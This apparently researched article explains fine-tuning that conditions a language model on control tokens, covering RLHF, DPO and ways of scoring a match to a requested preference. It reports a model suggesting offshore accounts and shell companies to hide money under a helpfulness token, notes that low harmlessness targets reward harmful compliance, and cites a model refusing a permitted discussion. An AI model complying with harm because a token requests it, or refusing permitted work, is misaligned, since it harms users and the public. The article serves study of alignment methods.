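# Fine-tuning objectives that reward a language model for following the preference named in its prompt

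## Reward-based fine-tuning and preferences named in the prompt

Fine-tuning is further training that developers give a large language model to change how it answers. Most fine-tuning works towards a single idea of a good answer. In another family of methods, the prompt includes a short marker, called a control token, that specifies which preference the answer should satisfy. Training rewards answers that match the token and penalises others, so the same answer can be rewarded with one token and penalised with another.

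A conditioned preference is a ranking of answers that depends on the control token, such as a rule in the prompt, as well as on the question. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) asked two models for a story about a character who opens a bar in their community. The system prompt, the text that a developer places ahead of the user's message, contained a rule for a book publisher in Arab and Islamic regions that disallowed alcoholic drinks. One model wrote about a cosy bar with cold beer and wine, and the other wrote about Amira, whose bar serves fresh juice, coffee and tea. Amira's story is the better answer under that rule. If the rule were for a publisher that had no objection to alcohol, the beer story would rank higher because it answers the request plainly, while the juice bar would be an odd detour.

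### Policy, reward and penalty

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a numerical reward, and its term for the thing under training is the policy. A language model's policy is a probability distribution over answers $y$ given a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. The model composes an answer out of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and everything before it. (A control token, despite the name, can run to many of these.)

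A freshly pretrained model makes a poor assistant, because it imitates whatever its training text contains. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer wants the model to know about it, but not to repeat it in half of its answers. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers and raise the probability of those answers by minimising

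$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $D$ for the collection. As Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, point out, this loss reinforces every token of the collected answers equally. The only judgement of quality lies in what the developers chose to collect, and no bad answer ever appears as bad. Developers then usually freeze a copy of the resulting model and keep it as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, from which later training should not drift too far.

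The next step brings in comparisons. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early experiments that people struggle to give consistent numerical marks, and that comparisons are almost as useful. They had labellers pick the best of four texts and fitted a reward model to the choices. A reward model is a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. Later work mostly uses pairs, with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The Bradley–Terry model turns the gap between their rewards into a probability of winning:

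$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If the rewards differ by 1, the answer with the higher reward has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. Training the reward model means choosing its parameters to minimise $-\log P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$, averaged over the recorded comparisons. This loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it. The rewards therefore rank only answers to the same prompt.

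Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to work. The policy writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimization, PPO) adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The procedure as a whole goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The second term is the KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Draw answers from the policy, take for each one the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model, and average:

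$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on answers that are unlikely under the reference model. If the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is $0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1\ln 0.2$, or about 0.37. The factor $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

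Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty for several reasons. It preserves some variety in the answers and keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are still valid. In their story-continuation task, they asked labellers to judge only style, so the penalty also served to keep the text coherent and on topic. The penalty cannot correct a reward that measures the wrong thing, however. The summarising models in the same work, trained on 60,000 human samples, mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and some labellers seem to have used it as a quick sign of accuracy.

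RLHF also requires a lot of memory. Wang and colleagues count four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that PPO needs for its estimates. In mathematics and programming, the learned reward can be replaced by a program that checks whether the final answer is right or the code passes its tests.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known property of the RLHF objective: for any reward, the best possible policy is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward,

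$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so that term drops out of the Bradley–Terry gap, and what remains is an implicit reward that the policy itself supplies, $s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$. DPO puts this into the reward model's loss in place of $r$:

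$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Each update pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down, most strongly when the rejected answer still has the higher implicit reward. The formula keeps the reference model, so the KL penalty remains implicitly.

### What a control token looks like

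In all these formulas, the policy depends only on the question $x$. Adding a control token $c$ to the prompt makes the policy $\pi(y \mid x, c)$, and the reward can depend on $c$ as well.

The simplest token is a word or a special symbol. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) puts a code naming the kind of text in front of the prompt. Given the opening words "A knife", the model produced a passage with a scream and a spider under the code Horror, and a four-star product review under the code Reviews.

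A prompt can state a preference more exactly with a score. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses tags such as Helpfulness 5 or Harmlessness 1. When asked for ways to hide money from law enforcement, with helpfulness and honesty both set to 5, the model listed offshore accounts and shell companies. With Harmlessness 5 added, it discouraged the idea and suggested legal tax planning. The score is a target, so an answer can be too helpful for a request for helpfulness 3, as well as not helpful enough. A requested length is also a target. *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) appends "Think for n tokens" to a mathematics problem, with a number in place of n.

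In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a list of weights in the prompt, one for each quality, none negative and all summing to 1. Weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on humour specify how to trade the two off when they conflict, unlike target scores, which an answer can overshoot. The distinction is a little less clear in practice, because their training also pulls the average rewards towards the weights.

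The richest form of preference is a written rule like the publisher's. One rule in Zhang and colleagues' work, for a game studio, allows bloody fights but no severed limbs, a distinction that would be awkward to express as a score. Their system prompts can also contain rules that never came up in training, so it matters who writes them. Zhang and colleagues want the model's provider to review each rule from an authorised customer, and ordinary users to have access only to the model with the approved rule in place.

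### A short history

The idea predates chat assistants. Keskar and colleagues trained CTRL, a 1.63-billion-parameter model, on 140 gigabytes of text. Each sequence began with a code for its source, such as Wikipedia, a book collection, product reviews or a Reddit forum, so nobody had to label the text by hand. The loss was ordinary next-token prediction with the code added to the context. Reviews could also carry a star rating as another code, an early example of requesting a quality by number.

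In *Decision Transformer* (2021), Chen, Lu and colleagues applied the same idea to reinforcement learning. Their data were recordings of video games and simulated robots, much of it mediocre play. Before each recorded action they inserted the return-to-go, which is the total reward still to come in that recording. After training, a user prompts the model with a high return, and the model produces the kind of action that went with such returns. The program subtracts each reward from the target as it comes in. In a small demonstration on a graph, a model trained only on random walks produced shortest paths when prompted with the highest possible return. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the approach's central limitation is in trajectory stitching, which means joining good stretches from different recordings into a run better than any of them.

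Language-model developers applied the scheme to quality scores. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes a version called SteerLM, in which one model predicts scores for a large set of answers on several attributes. A second model, here Llama 2 with up to 70 billion parameters, learns to reproduce each answer given its scores. Guo and colleagues added preference pairs in early 2024, and Aggarwal and Welleck used reinforcement learning in 2025 to train models to follow requested lengths.

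Users now encounter this idea in the effort settings of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes how one developer trained a model for such control, using instructions that set a maximum of between 1,024 and 16,384 thinking tokens. A program can also control the length without any training, by cutting the reasoning off at the limit or inserting the word "Wait" to prolong it. Aggarwal and Welleck object that the cut often falls in the middle of a step and lowers accuracy.

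### Why developers want it

An ordinary reward model merges the judgements of all its labellers into one number, even though labellers differ. Even members of Ziegler's team, who had a shared understanding of the task, agreed only about 60% of the time when picking the best of four texts, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Optimisation can make such a split much more lopsided. Suppose 60% of users like a short answer to some question and 40% like a long one. The fitted reward gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41, in favour of the short answer. With a reference model that splits evenly and $\beta = 0.1$, the formula for the best policy gives the short answer a probability of 98%. The 40% who prefer a long answer then almost never get one, although the reward model fits the data perfectly. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the same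 skew towards the majority in ordinary DPO, which assumes that everyone has the same preferences. He and colleagues use "alignment" to mean optimisation towards a fixed preference, and "controllability" to mean the systematic change of behaviour when the user specifies a different one.

Even when people agree on the qualities they want in a model, those qualities can conflict. Guo and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on data for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together. After supervised fine-tuning alone, it scored 6.53 out of 10 for helpfulness and 2.58 for harmlessness on prompts designed to get round its safeguards. After DPO, its harmlessness score rose to 5.14 and its helpfulness score fell to 5.99. A single compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness would not suit either a children's tutor or a security researcher particularly well.

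Training a separate model for each preference would solve this, but Zhang et al. consider it prohibitively expensive to do for every user group because the groups are so varied and modern fine-tuning runs are so large. He et al. compare how many training runs each method needs. Conventional RLHF with several objectives needs one per preference. Rewarded soups, a method that averages the parameters of models trained on different rewards, needs one per reward. A policy that takes the preference as input needs one in total, and He et al. report that its cost is comparable to that of ordinary RLHF.

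An even simpler approach is to write the preference into the prompt of an ordinary model, without special training. Zhang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini. Their score goes up for helpful answers that follow the rule and down for helpful answers that break it. Instructions alone lowered the score from 0.281 to 0.251, and five worked examples lowered it further, to 0.222. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was instead too restrictive. Under a rule for a public prosecutor's office that explicitly allowed discussion of bias in the choice of victims, it refused to discuss why all the targets in a case were male students of colour. Both are small models from 2024, and a stronger model may well follow a written rule better without this training.

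## Scoring how well an output matches the requested preference

A match score, $r(x,c,y)$, is a reward that measures how well the answer $y$ to a question $x$ satisfies the preference named by the control token $c$. Developers compute it in four main ways.

### Four kinds of match score

A category match scores 1 if the answer falls in the requested category and 0 if it doesn't. *Generating Summaries with Controllable Readability Levels* (Ribeiro, Bansal and Dreyer, 2023) measures the readability of news summaries by Flesch Reading Ease, a formula that uses sentence length and syllable counts and gives easier texts higher scores. One version of its instructions divides the scale into four categories: 80 and above for an 11-year-old, 60 to 80 for middle school, 40 to 60 for high school, and below 40 for college. If a category match used these boundaries, a request for middle-school level would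 give 1 to a summary at 61 and 0 to one at 59, though the two would be about equally easy to read. A summary at 10 would also get 0.

Distance to a target value avoids these jumps. The plainest version is $-|p-c|$, where $p$ is the answer's measured score and $c$ the requested one. Tuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safety and Helpfulness Balanced Responses via Controllable Large Language Models*, square the distance instead, for helpfulness ($h$) and safety ($s$) on scales from 0 to 1:

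$$r = 1 - (p_h - c_h)^2 - (p_s - c_s)^2$$

With a squared penalty, a miss of 0.2 lowers the reward by 0.04, while a miss of 0.8 lowers it by 0.64. The stated range of this reward is 0 to 1, but an answer that misses both targets completely gets −1. Ribeiro and colleagues use a bell curve, $\exp\!\big(-(p-c)^2/2\sigma^2\big)$, where $p-c$ is the difference between the requested and actual Flesch scores and $\sigma$ is 10 points, half the width of a reading level. A summary exactly on target gets 1, and misses of 10, 20 and 30 points get 0.61, 0.14 and 0.01. They started from a model that had already learned to follow numerical requests, and reinforcement learning with this reward reduced its average miss from 15.1 points to 11.8.

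A weighted sum, $\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)$, suits a token that lists the importance of several qualities. It contains no target.

A written rule has no scale, so developers give the rule, the question and the answer to a judge, usually another language model, and use its verdict as the score. Zhang and colleagues prompt GPT-4 for +1 if the answer is safe under the rule and −1 if it isn't. This method works for any preference that can be put into words, but any mistakes the judge makes end up in the score. The wording given to the judge also matters. In a related task, sorting prompts by type of risk, GPT-4's labels matched people's 83% of the time with Zhang and colleagues' short list of categories, and 65% of the time with a longer list whose definitions overlapped more.

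A high match score doesn't make an answer good. In *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025), GPT-4o mini rates from 0 to 10 how strongly an answer shows the requested attributes, and its instructions tell it to ignore factual correctness. A false answer in the right style can therefore score 10. That is reasonable for checking whether a style is present, but an objective with only this score would contain nothing to keep the answers true. *RealControlBench* (2026) keeps the two measurements apart and treats control as a constrained problem:

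$$\max_a\; G(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_U(a) \le \rho_U$$

Here $a$ is a way of steering the model, such as a prompt. $G$ is the gain in the requested behaviour, $L_U$ is the loss of performance on the underlying task, and $\rho_U$ is the largest loss allowed.

### A target on a five-point scale

Guo and colleagues wrote a formula for prompts that request a level for some qualities and leave others open. Let $p_i$ be the answer's measured score for quality $i$ and $c_i$ the requested level. Each quality contributes

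$$g_i = \begin{cases} -\lambda_i\,|p_i - c_i| & \text{if the prompt requests a level for quality } i \\ p_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the match score is $R = \sum_i \omega_i\, g_i$. The factor $\lambda_i$ sets the cost of a miss, and $\omega_i$ sets how much the quality counts in the total.

Take helpfulness alone, on a scale from 1 to 5, with both factors equal to 1. Three answers then get these match scores:

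| Measured helpfulness | Target 5 | Target 3 | Target 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

No answer's score $p$ can exceed a target of 5, so the reward $-|p-5|$ equals $p-5$. This is the same as maximising the score, apart from a constant that cancels when training compares two answers to the same prompt. With a target of 3, an answer scoring 3 ranks above one scoring 5. Answers scoring 5 and 1 tie, although one is excellent and the other useless, so a developer who thinks one of those misses is worse has to add a term that penalises it more. With a target of 1, lower scores earn higher rewards.

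Distance scoring therefore differs from maximisation only when the target is below the top of the scale. (Squaring the distance would give 0, −4 and −16 for a target of 5, which changes the gaps but not the order.) Guo and colleagues set the tokens to 5 when they compared their model with others on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, so that comparison tests maximisation. Only their separate test with lower levels shows whether the model can produce output at a chosen level.

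The factor $\lambda$ matters when the prompt leaves a quality open. Suppose the prompt requests helpfulness 3 and says nothing about honesty. One answer scores 3 on both and another scores 5 on both. With $\lambda = 1$ and equal $\omega$, the first answer totals $0 + 3$ and the second $-2 + 5$, so they tie. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value that Guo and colleagues report for their training data, the second answer's total rises to $-1 + 5 = 4$, so it wins despite missing the helpfulness target by two levels. In their experiments, a larger $\lambda$ strengthened control, while overall performance first rose and then fell. They considered 0.4 a good compromise.

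### Why a weight is not a target

Weights set how much a point of one quality is worth in points of another. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on humour, one point of helpfulness is worth four points of humour. A target instead sets the score at which to stop increasing a quality, and does not specify how to trade one quality against another.

A weight and a requested level are easy to confuse because both are numbers next to the name of a quality. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on answers whose measured rewards appeared in the prompt, so a number in the prompt works as a requested level. Their users, however, supply weights, which had to be converted into levels. The direct conversion applies each weight to the range of rewards in the training data, so that a weight of 0 maps to the lowest reward and a weight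 of 1 to the highest. Two equal weights then map to the midpoint of both ranges, so a user who cares equally about helpfulness and harmlessness ends up requesting mediocre levels of both.

Their alternative is to work out which levels would maximise the weighted sum, given an assumption about how much the qualities conflict. A parameter $p$ (not the measured score above) expresses the assumption. At $p = 2$, the attainable combinations of two qualities form a quarter circle, so a high level of one limits the other. At $p = \infty$ they form a square, and both qualities can reach the maximum together. The strict solution at $p = \infty$ would be to request the maximum of everything and ignore the weights. Yang and colleagues therefore adjust it by hand. With $N$ qualities, any quality with a weight of at least $1/N$ gets the maximum, and one with a smaller weight $w$ gets a fraction $Nw$ of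 its range. On a scale from 1 to 5, the three translations produce these requests:

| Weights | Direct | $p = 2$ | $p = \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 3.0 and 3.0 | 3.8 and 3.8 | 5.0 and 5.0 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 4.2 and 1.8 | 4.9 and 2.0 | 5.0 and 2.6 |

In tests on assistant dialogues and summaries of Reddit posts, Yang and colleagues got better trade-offs from both alternatives than from the direct translation, and the two alternatives performed similarly. Requesting 5 and 5 avoids asking for less than the model can do, though the model may not be able to deliver both.

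The opposite mistake is to treat a target score as a weight. If a developer turns "helpfulness 3 out of 5" into a weight of 0.6, an answer scoring 5 earns more reward than one scoring 3, even though the prompt asked for a 3. For a single quality, every positive weight ranks answers the same way, so requests for 2, 3 and 4 would all teach the same behaviour.

With two qualities, changing the weights changes the ranking, but a balanced answer may never rank first. Suppose the best available answers score 5 and 1, 1 and 5, or 2.5 and 2.5. The balanced answer's weighted sum is always 2.5, while at least one of the lopsided answers has a weighted sum of 3 or more. He et al. found something similar in a small simulation of a fisherman who can catch fish or gather wood. They trained policies on weighted sums with weights from 0.1 to 0.9, and one activity often dominated.

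### Hard cases

Sometimes no good answer can meet the target. Suppose a user asks for a 50-token proof, but the shortest correct proof takes 400 tokens. The distance score ranks a wrong proof of exactly 50 tokens above the correct one, which misses the target by 350. A limit on lost correctness, like the constraint in *RealControlBench*, would rule out the wrong proof and leave the shortest correct one as the best available. The bell curve also gives almost no reward to any answer far from the target, so the policy gains little by reducing a very large miss to a large one.

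Two tokens can conflict, as Helpfulness 5 and Harmlessness 5 do when the question is how to hide money from law enforcement. If the score adds up the distances from the requested values, the scales determine which answer scores best. The safety data of Guo and colleagues label a harmless answer 1 and a harmful one 0, so a harmful answer with helpfulness 5 misses by 1 in total and beats a bare refusal with helpfulness 1, which misses by 4. If developers instead write the labels as 5 and 1 to match the other tokens, both answers miss by 4, and an answer about legal tax planning with helpfulness 3 does better, missing by 2. GPT-4, which Guo and colleagues used as a judge, rated their model's legal advice as outstandingly helpful "within the context of legal and ethical financial practices". This removes the conflict only by changing what counts as helpful.

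When the prompt requests low quality, a bad answer gets full marks. Wrong, rude and off-topic answers all get the same match score if each is rated 1 for quality. Guo and colleagues' model learned to follow such requests. GPT-4 rated its answers 1.29, 5.33 and 6.92 out of 10 when the prompt contained tokens for helpfulness 1, 3 and 5. Level 4 got 6.87, so the top two levels barely differed. Whether a low level is bad depends on the quality being scored. A summary with a low readability score can suit a college student, who may want the more specific detail. But a low harmlessness target is a request for harm, and the match score rewards the model for complying. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse the tokens in this way, and their formula sets no minimum level.

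Some tokens are irrelevant to the question. Tuan and colleagues give the example "List some BBQ menus", to which nearly every answer is safe. The safety part of the match score is then about the same for every answer, so it rightly has little effect on the comparison. But a request for low safety will look like a failure of control in any overall average, so Tuan and colleagues also correlate requested and measured scores within each prompt before averaging over prompts.

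A trained model may still react to the irrelevant token. On a general set of questions, Guo and colleagues' model scored 7.11 for helpfulness with the token Helpfulness 5 and 4.09 with Harmlessness 5. Their formula maximises helpfulness when the prompt doesn't specify it, so the drop more likely comes from the training data, where harmlessness ratings mostly accompanied harmful questions.

A judge doesn't need to be given the token if the token enters the score elsewhere. The reward models of Tuan and colleagues receive only the question and the answer, and the formula then compares their output with the requested level. But if such a judge's rating is the whole score, changing the token cannot change the ranking. Zhang and colleagues use two judges in their evaluation. One rates helpfulness from 0 to 1 without being given the rule. The other is given the rule, and its verdict is multiplied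 by the helpfulness rating. Suppose the helpfulness judge gives 0.9 to the story about a bar with beer and 0.6 to the one about a juice bar. The beer story ranks first on helpfulness alone, even for the publisher that disallows alcohol. Multiplying by the second judge's verdicts, −1 for the beer story and 1 for the juice bar story, changes the scores to −0.9 and 0.6.

A refusal often neither follows a written rule nor breaks it. Its helpfulness is 0, so its total in this evaluation is also 0, below a helpful answer that follows the rule and above a helpful one that breaks it. For training, Zhang and colleagues count errors instead. An answer gets a small penalty $\alpha$ for each category of risk that the rule allows, a large penalty $\beta$ for each category that it disallows, and a medium penalty $\gamma$ for not addressing the question. A useful answer with one allowed risk therefore ranks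 above a refusal, which ranks above an answer with a disallowed risk. But even with $\alpha < \gamma < \beta$, a refusal could rank above a useful answer with three allowed risks, because that answer gets a penalty of $3\alpha$, which could be more than $\gamma$.

Numerical targets can't treat a refusal as neutral, because it gets a helpfulness score like any other answer. Tuan and colleagues describe a refusal that declined to hurt the user and recommended professional help. The reward models used in training scored it as extremely safe and extremely helpful, but a second set, held back for testing, scored it as unhelpful. If the prompt requested high helpfulness, the refusal would therefore match the request well by the first set's scores and poorly by the second's.

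## How the conditioned objective relates to standard reward-based fine-tuning

Developers can train a model on a match score with the algorithms they already use for ordinary RLHF, because the conditioned objective is the standard objective applied to a longer prompt. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The control token is text that the model reads, so the token and the question together, $u = (c, x)$, form a single prompt.
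2. The match score gives each answer a number that depends only on the token, the question and the answer. It is therefore an ordinary reward, $r(u, y)$.
3. The developer decides how often each pair of token and question comes up, and the model's answers have no influence on this.
4. The reference model reads the same prompt and gives every answer a probability above zero.

If they hold, the conditioned objective is the RLHF objective with $u$ in place of $x$.

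### Deriving the optimum

For one prompt, the reward and the KL penalty combine into a single sum over answers:

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid u)\Big[r(u,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid u)}\Big] = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid u)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid u)\,e^{r(u,y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to one. Dividing it by its total, $Z(u) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid u)\,e^{r(u,y)/\beta}$, gives a proper distribution, $\pi^*$. The sum then equals

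$$\beta\log Z(u) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid u)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid u)\big)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when the policy equals $\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(y\mid x,c) = \frac{1}{Z(x,c)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,c)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,c,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Without the token, this is the formula from which Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, interprets the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior. The DPO derivation assumes that the policy can take any distribution for any prompt, but a neural network shares its parameters across prompts and may not be able to do that. Korbak proves that the objective then favours the attainable policy with the smallest divergence from $\pi^*$.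 With many prompts, the objective depends on the average divergence, so a network that cannot fit every token well will tend to fit the common ones.

The formula describes the optimal policy, which training may not reach. Ziegler and colleagues could measure the shortfall in one experiment, where a known classifier of positive and negative reviews supplied the reward. After 2 million continuations, their policy received clearly less reward than the optimal policy with the same divergence from the reference model. Longer training closed most of the gap.

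The second premise excludes some preferences that sound like ordinary requests. For example, a requirement that half of a model's texts mention women applies to the whole collection, as Korbak points out, and a reward for single texts cannot easily express it. The objective he and his colleagues use includes a term of this kind, which penalises the squared difference between the requested number and the average reward once the difference passes a threshold. If the requested number is 0.5, a model can satisfy the term by scoring 1 on half of its answers and 0 on the other half. If the squared difference were instead computed for each answer, every answer would receive a penalty of 0.25. PPO can still train on the term, because at any given moment it acts like a reward that pushes a quality down when its average is too high and up when it is too low. But this reward changes along with the policy,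 so the formula for $\pi^*$ doesn't apply.

### Rewarding a match and penalising a mismatch

Adding a number $f(x,c)$ to the score of every answer to a prompt $x$ with token $c$ doesn't change which policy is best, because it raises the objective by the average of $f$ for every policy. In the formula for the best policy, the factor $e^{f/\beta}$ multiplies both the numerator and $Z$, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove this for ordinary prompts. Here the token is part of the prompt, so the added number can differ between tokens.

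With only two possible answers, one matching and one not, it follows that rewarding the match with 2 points and charging the mismatch 2 points are the same operation. Scores of +1 and −1 are another way of writing it. Only the gap affects the optimum:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{match})}{\pi^*(\text{mismatch})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{match})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{mismatch})}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\text{gap}}{\beta}\Big)$$

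The gap and $\beta$ appear only as a ratio, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

A third option, such as a refusal, complicates this if its score stays at zero while the other two move. Take a reference model that gives a match, a mismatch and a refusal a probability of one third each, with $\beta = 1$:

| Scores for match, mismatch, refusal | Match | Mismatch | Refusal |
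|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 79% | 11% | 11% |
| 1, −1, 0 | 67% | 9% | 24% |
| 0, −2, 0 | 47% | 6% | 47% |

The match is 7.4 times as likely as the mismatch in every row, but the share of refusals more than quadruples across the rows. In the last row, a refusal avoids the penalty just as a match does. The result about constants still holds, because it applies only when all the scores shift by the same amount. For example, scores of 0, −2 and −1 would reproduce the middle row exactly. But a developer who penalises mismatches also determines how attractive a refusal is, perhaps without noticing.

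Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed score of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the required place. They had shifted and rescaled the reward model so that the language model's continuations before fine-tuning had an average score of 0 and a variance of 1, which put −1 one standard deviation below average. If the average had been −5, the same −1 would have rewarded the model for leaving out the full stop.

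The choice of constant can also affect how well training works, even when the optimum stays the same. REINFORCE, the simplest of the usual algorithms, samples an answer and adjusts the parameters to make that answer more likely, in proportion to its reward. For example, suppose a policy has one parameter, the log-odds of the match, and currently picks each answer half the time. With scores of +1 and −1, the parameter rises by 0.5 (times the learning rate) whichever answer is sampled. With scores of 102 and 100, the gap and the average step are the same, but the individual steps are +51 and −50, so the average over a small sample would be mostly noise.

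The standard remedy is a baseline, an estimate of the average reward that the algorithm subtracts before each step. Wang and colleagues show that this leaves the average step unchanged, because the probabilities of all answers sum to one, so raising some lowers others. In conditioned training, the baseline should depend on the token too. If answers score around 100 under one token and around 0 under another, a shared baseline of 50 would remove little of the noise. PPO's value model can estimate a different baseline for each token because it reads the whole prompt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does this automatically because it compares several answers to the same prompt.

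All of this assumes that the answers come from the current policy. In rejection fine-tuning, which Wang and colleagues also describe, a model generates answers once, and developers train it to imitate the correct ones. Each correct answer has a weight of 1 and each wrong one a weight of 0. Subtracting 1 from both weights would give the correct answers a weight of 0, leaving the model no answers to imitate. When the set of answers is fixed, adding a constant to every weight also trains the model to imitate the whole set, including the wrong answers.

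### A policy that ignores the token

A token-blind policy gives the same answers regardless of the control token. The reward it can collect depends on how often each token occurs in the training data.

Suppose a question has a short answer and a long one, and each has a token that requests it. The reward is +1 if the answer matches the token and −1 if it doesn't. The reference model gives each answer a probability of 0.5 under both tokens, and $\beta = 1$. A policy conditioned on the token then picks the matching answer with probability $e/(e + e^{-1})$, or 88%, and its average reward is $0.88 - 0.12 = 0.76$. This average is the same for both tokens, so it doesn't depend on how often each one appears.

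A token-blind policy can respond only to the average reward of each answer. If the "short" token makes up a share $q$ of the data, the short answer earns $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$ on average and the long answer earns $1 - 2q$. When the tokens are equally common, both averages are 0, so the policy stays at the reference model and earns 0. (Preference pairs that reverse with the token cancel in a similar way.) When the "short" token makes up 90% of the data, the averages are 0.8 and −0.8. The best token-blind policy then gives the short answer 83% of the time and earns $0.8 \times (0.83 - 0.17) = 0.53$.

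| Share of the more common token | Average reward, token-blind | Matches overall | Matches under the rarer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 0.15 | 58% | 31% |
| 90% | 0.53 | 77% | 17% |
| 99% | 0.74 | 87% | 12% |

The policy that reads the token scores 0.76 and 88% throughout. At a share of 99%, the two policies have almost the same average reward, although one of them has no controllability. A developer therefore has to check the match rate for each token separately.

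Imbalance also weakens the incentive to learn the distinction. After subtracting the KL penalty, the policy that uses the token scores 0.43 on the objective. The best policy that ignores the token scores 0 when the tokens are balanced and 0.29 when one token appears in 90% of prompts, so the gain from using the token falls from 0.43 to 0.14. The optimum is the same in both cases, but under the imbalance, prompts with the rare token contribute only a tenth of each average update.

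Balancing the tokens over the whole dataset isn't enough. Suppose half the prompts carry the "short" token and half the "long" one, but all the short requests are about cooking and all the long ones about law. A policy can then earn the full 0.76 by inferring the desired length from the subject and ignoring the token. It will give a long answer to any legal question, even when the user requests a short one. Guo and colleagues' data had a similar correlation, because harmlessness ratings mostly accompanied harmful questions. The safest design pairs the same question with different tokens, so that only the token predicts which answer will earn the reward.

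### What the longer prompt leaves open

The equivalence takes the distribution of prompts as given. In ordinary RLHF, developers largely collect prompts from people, while here they also have to decide which tokens to attach to them. He and colleagues sample from eleven preset pairs of weights, from 0 and 1 to 1 and 0 in steps of 0.1. An even spread like this gives rare requests as much influence as common ones. If nearly all users will request the same thing, much of the training goes to other requests, and a model of limited capacity may serve the majority slightly worse. The reward formula does not determine whether this tradeoff is worthwhile.

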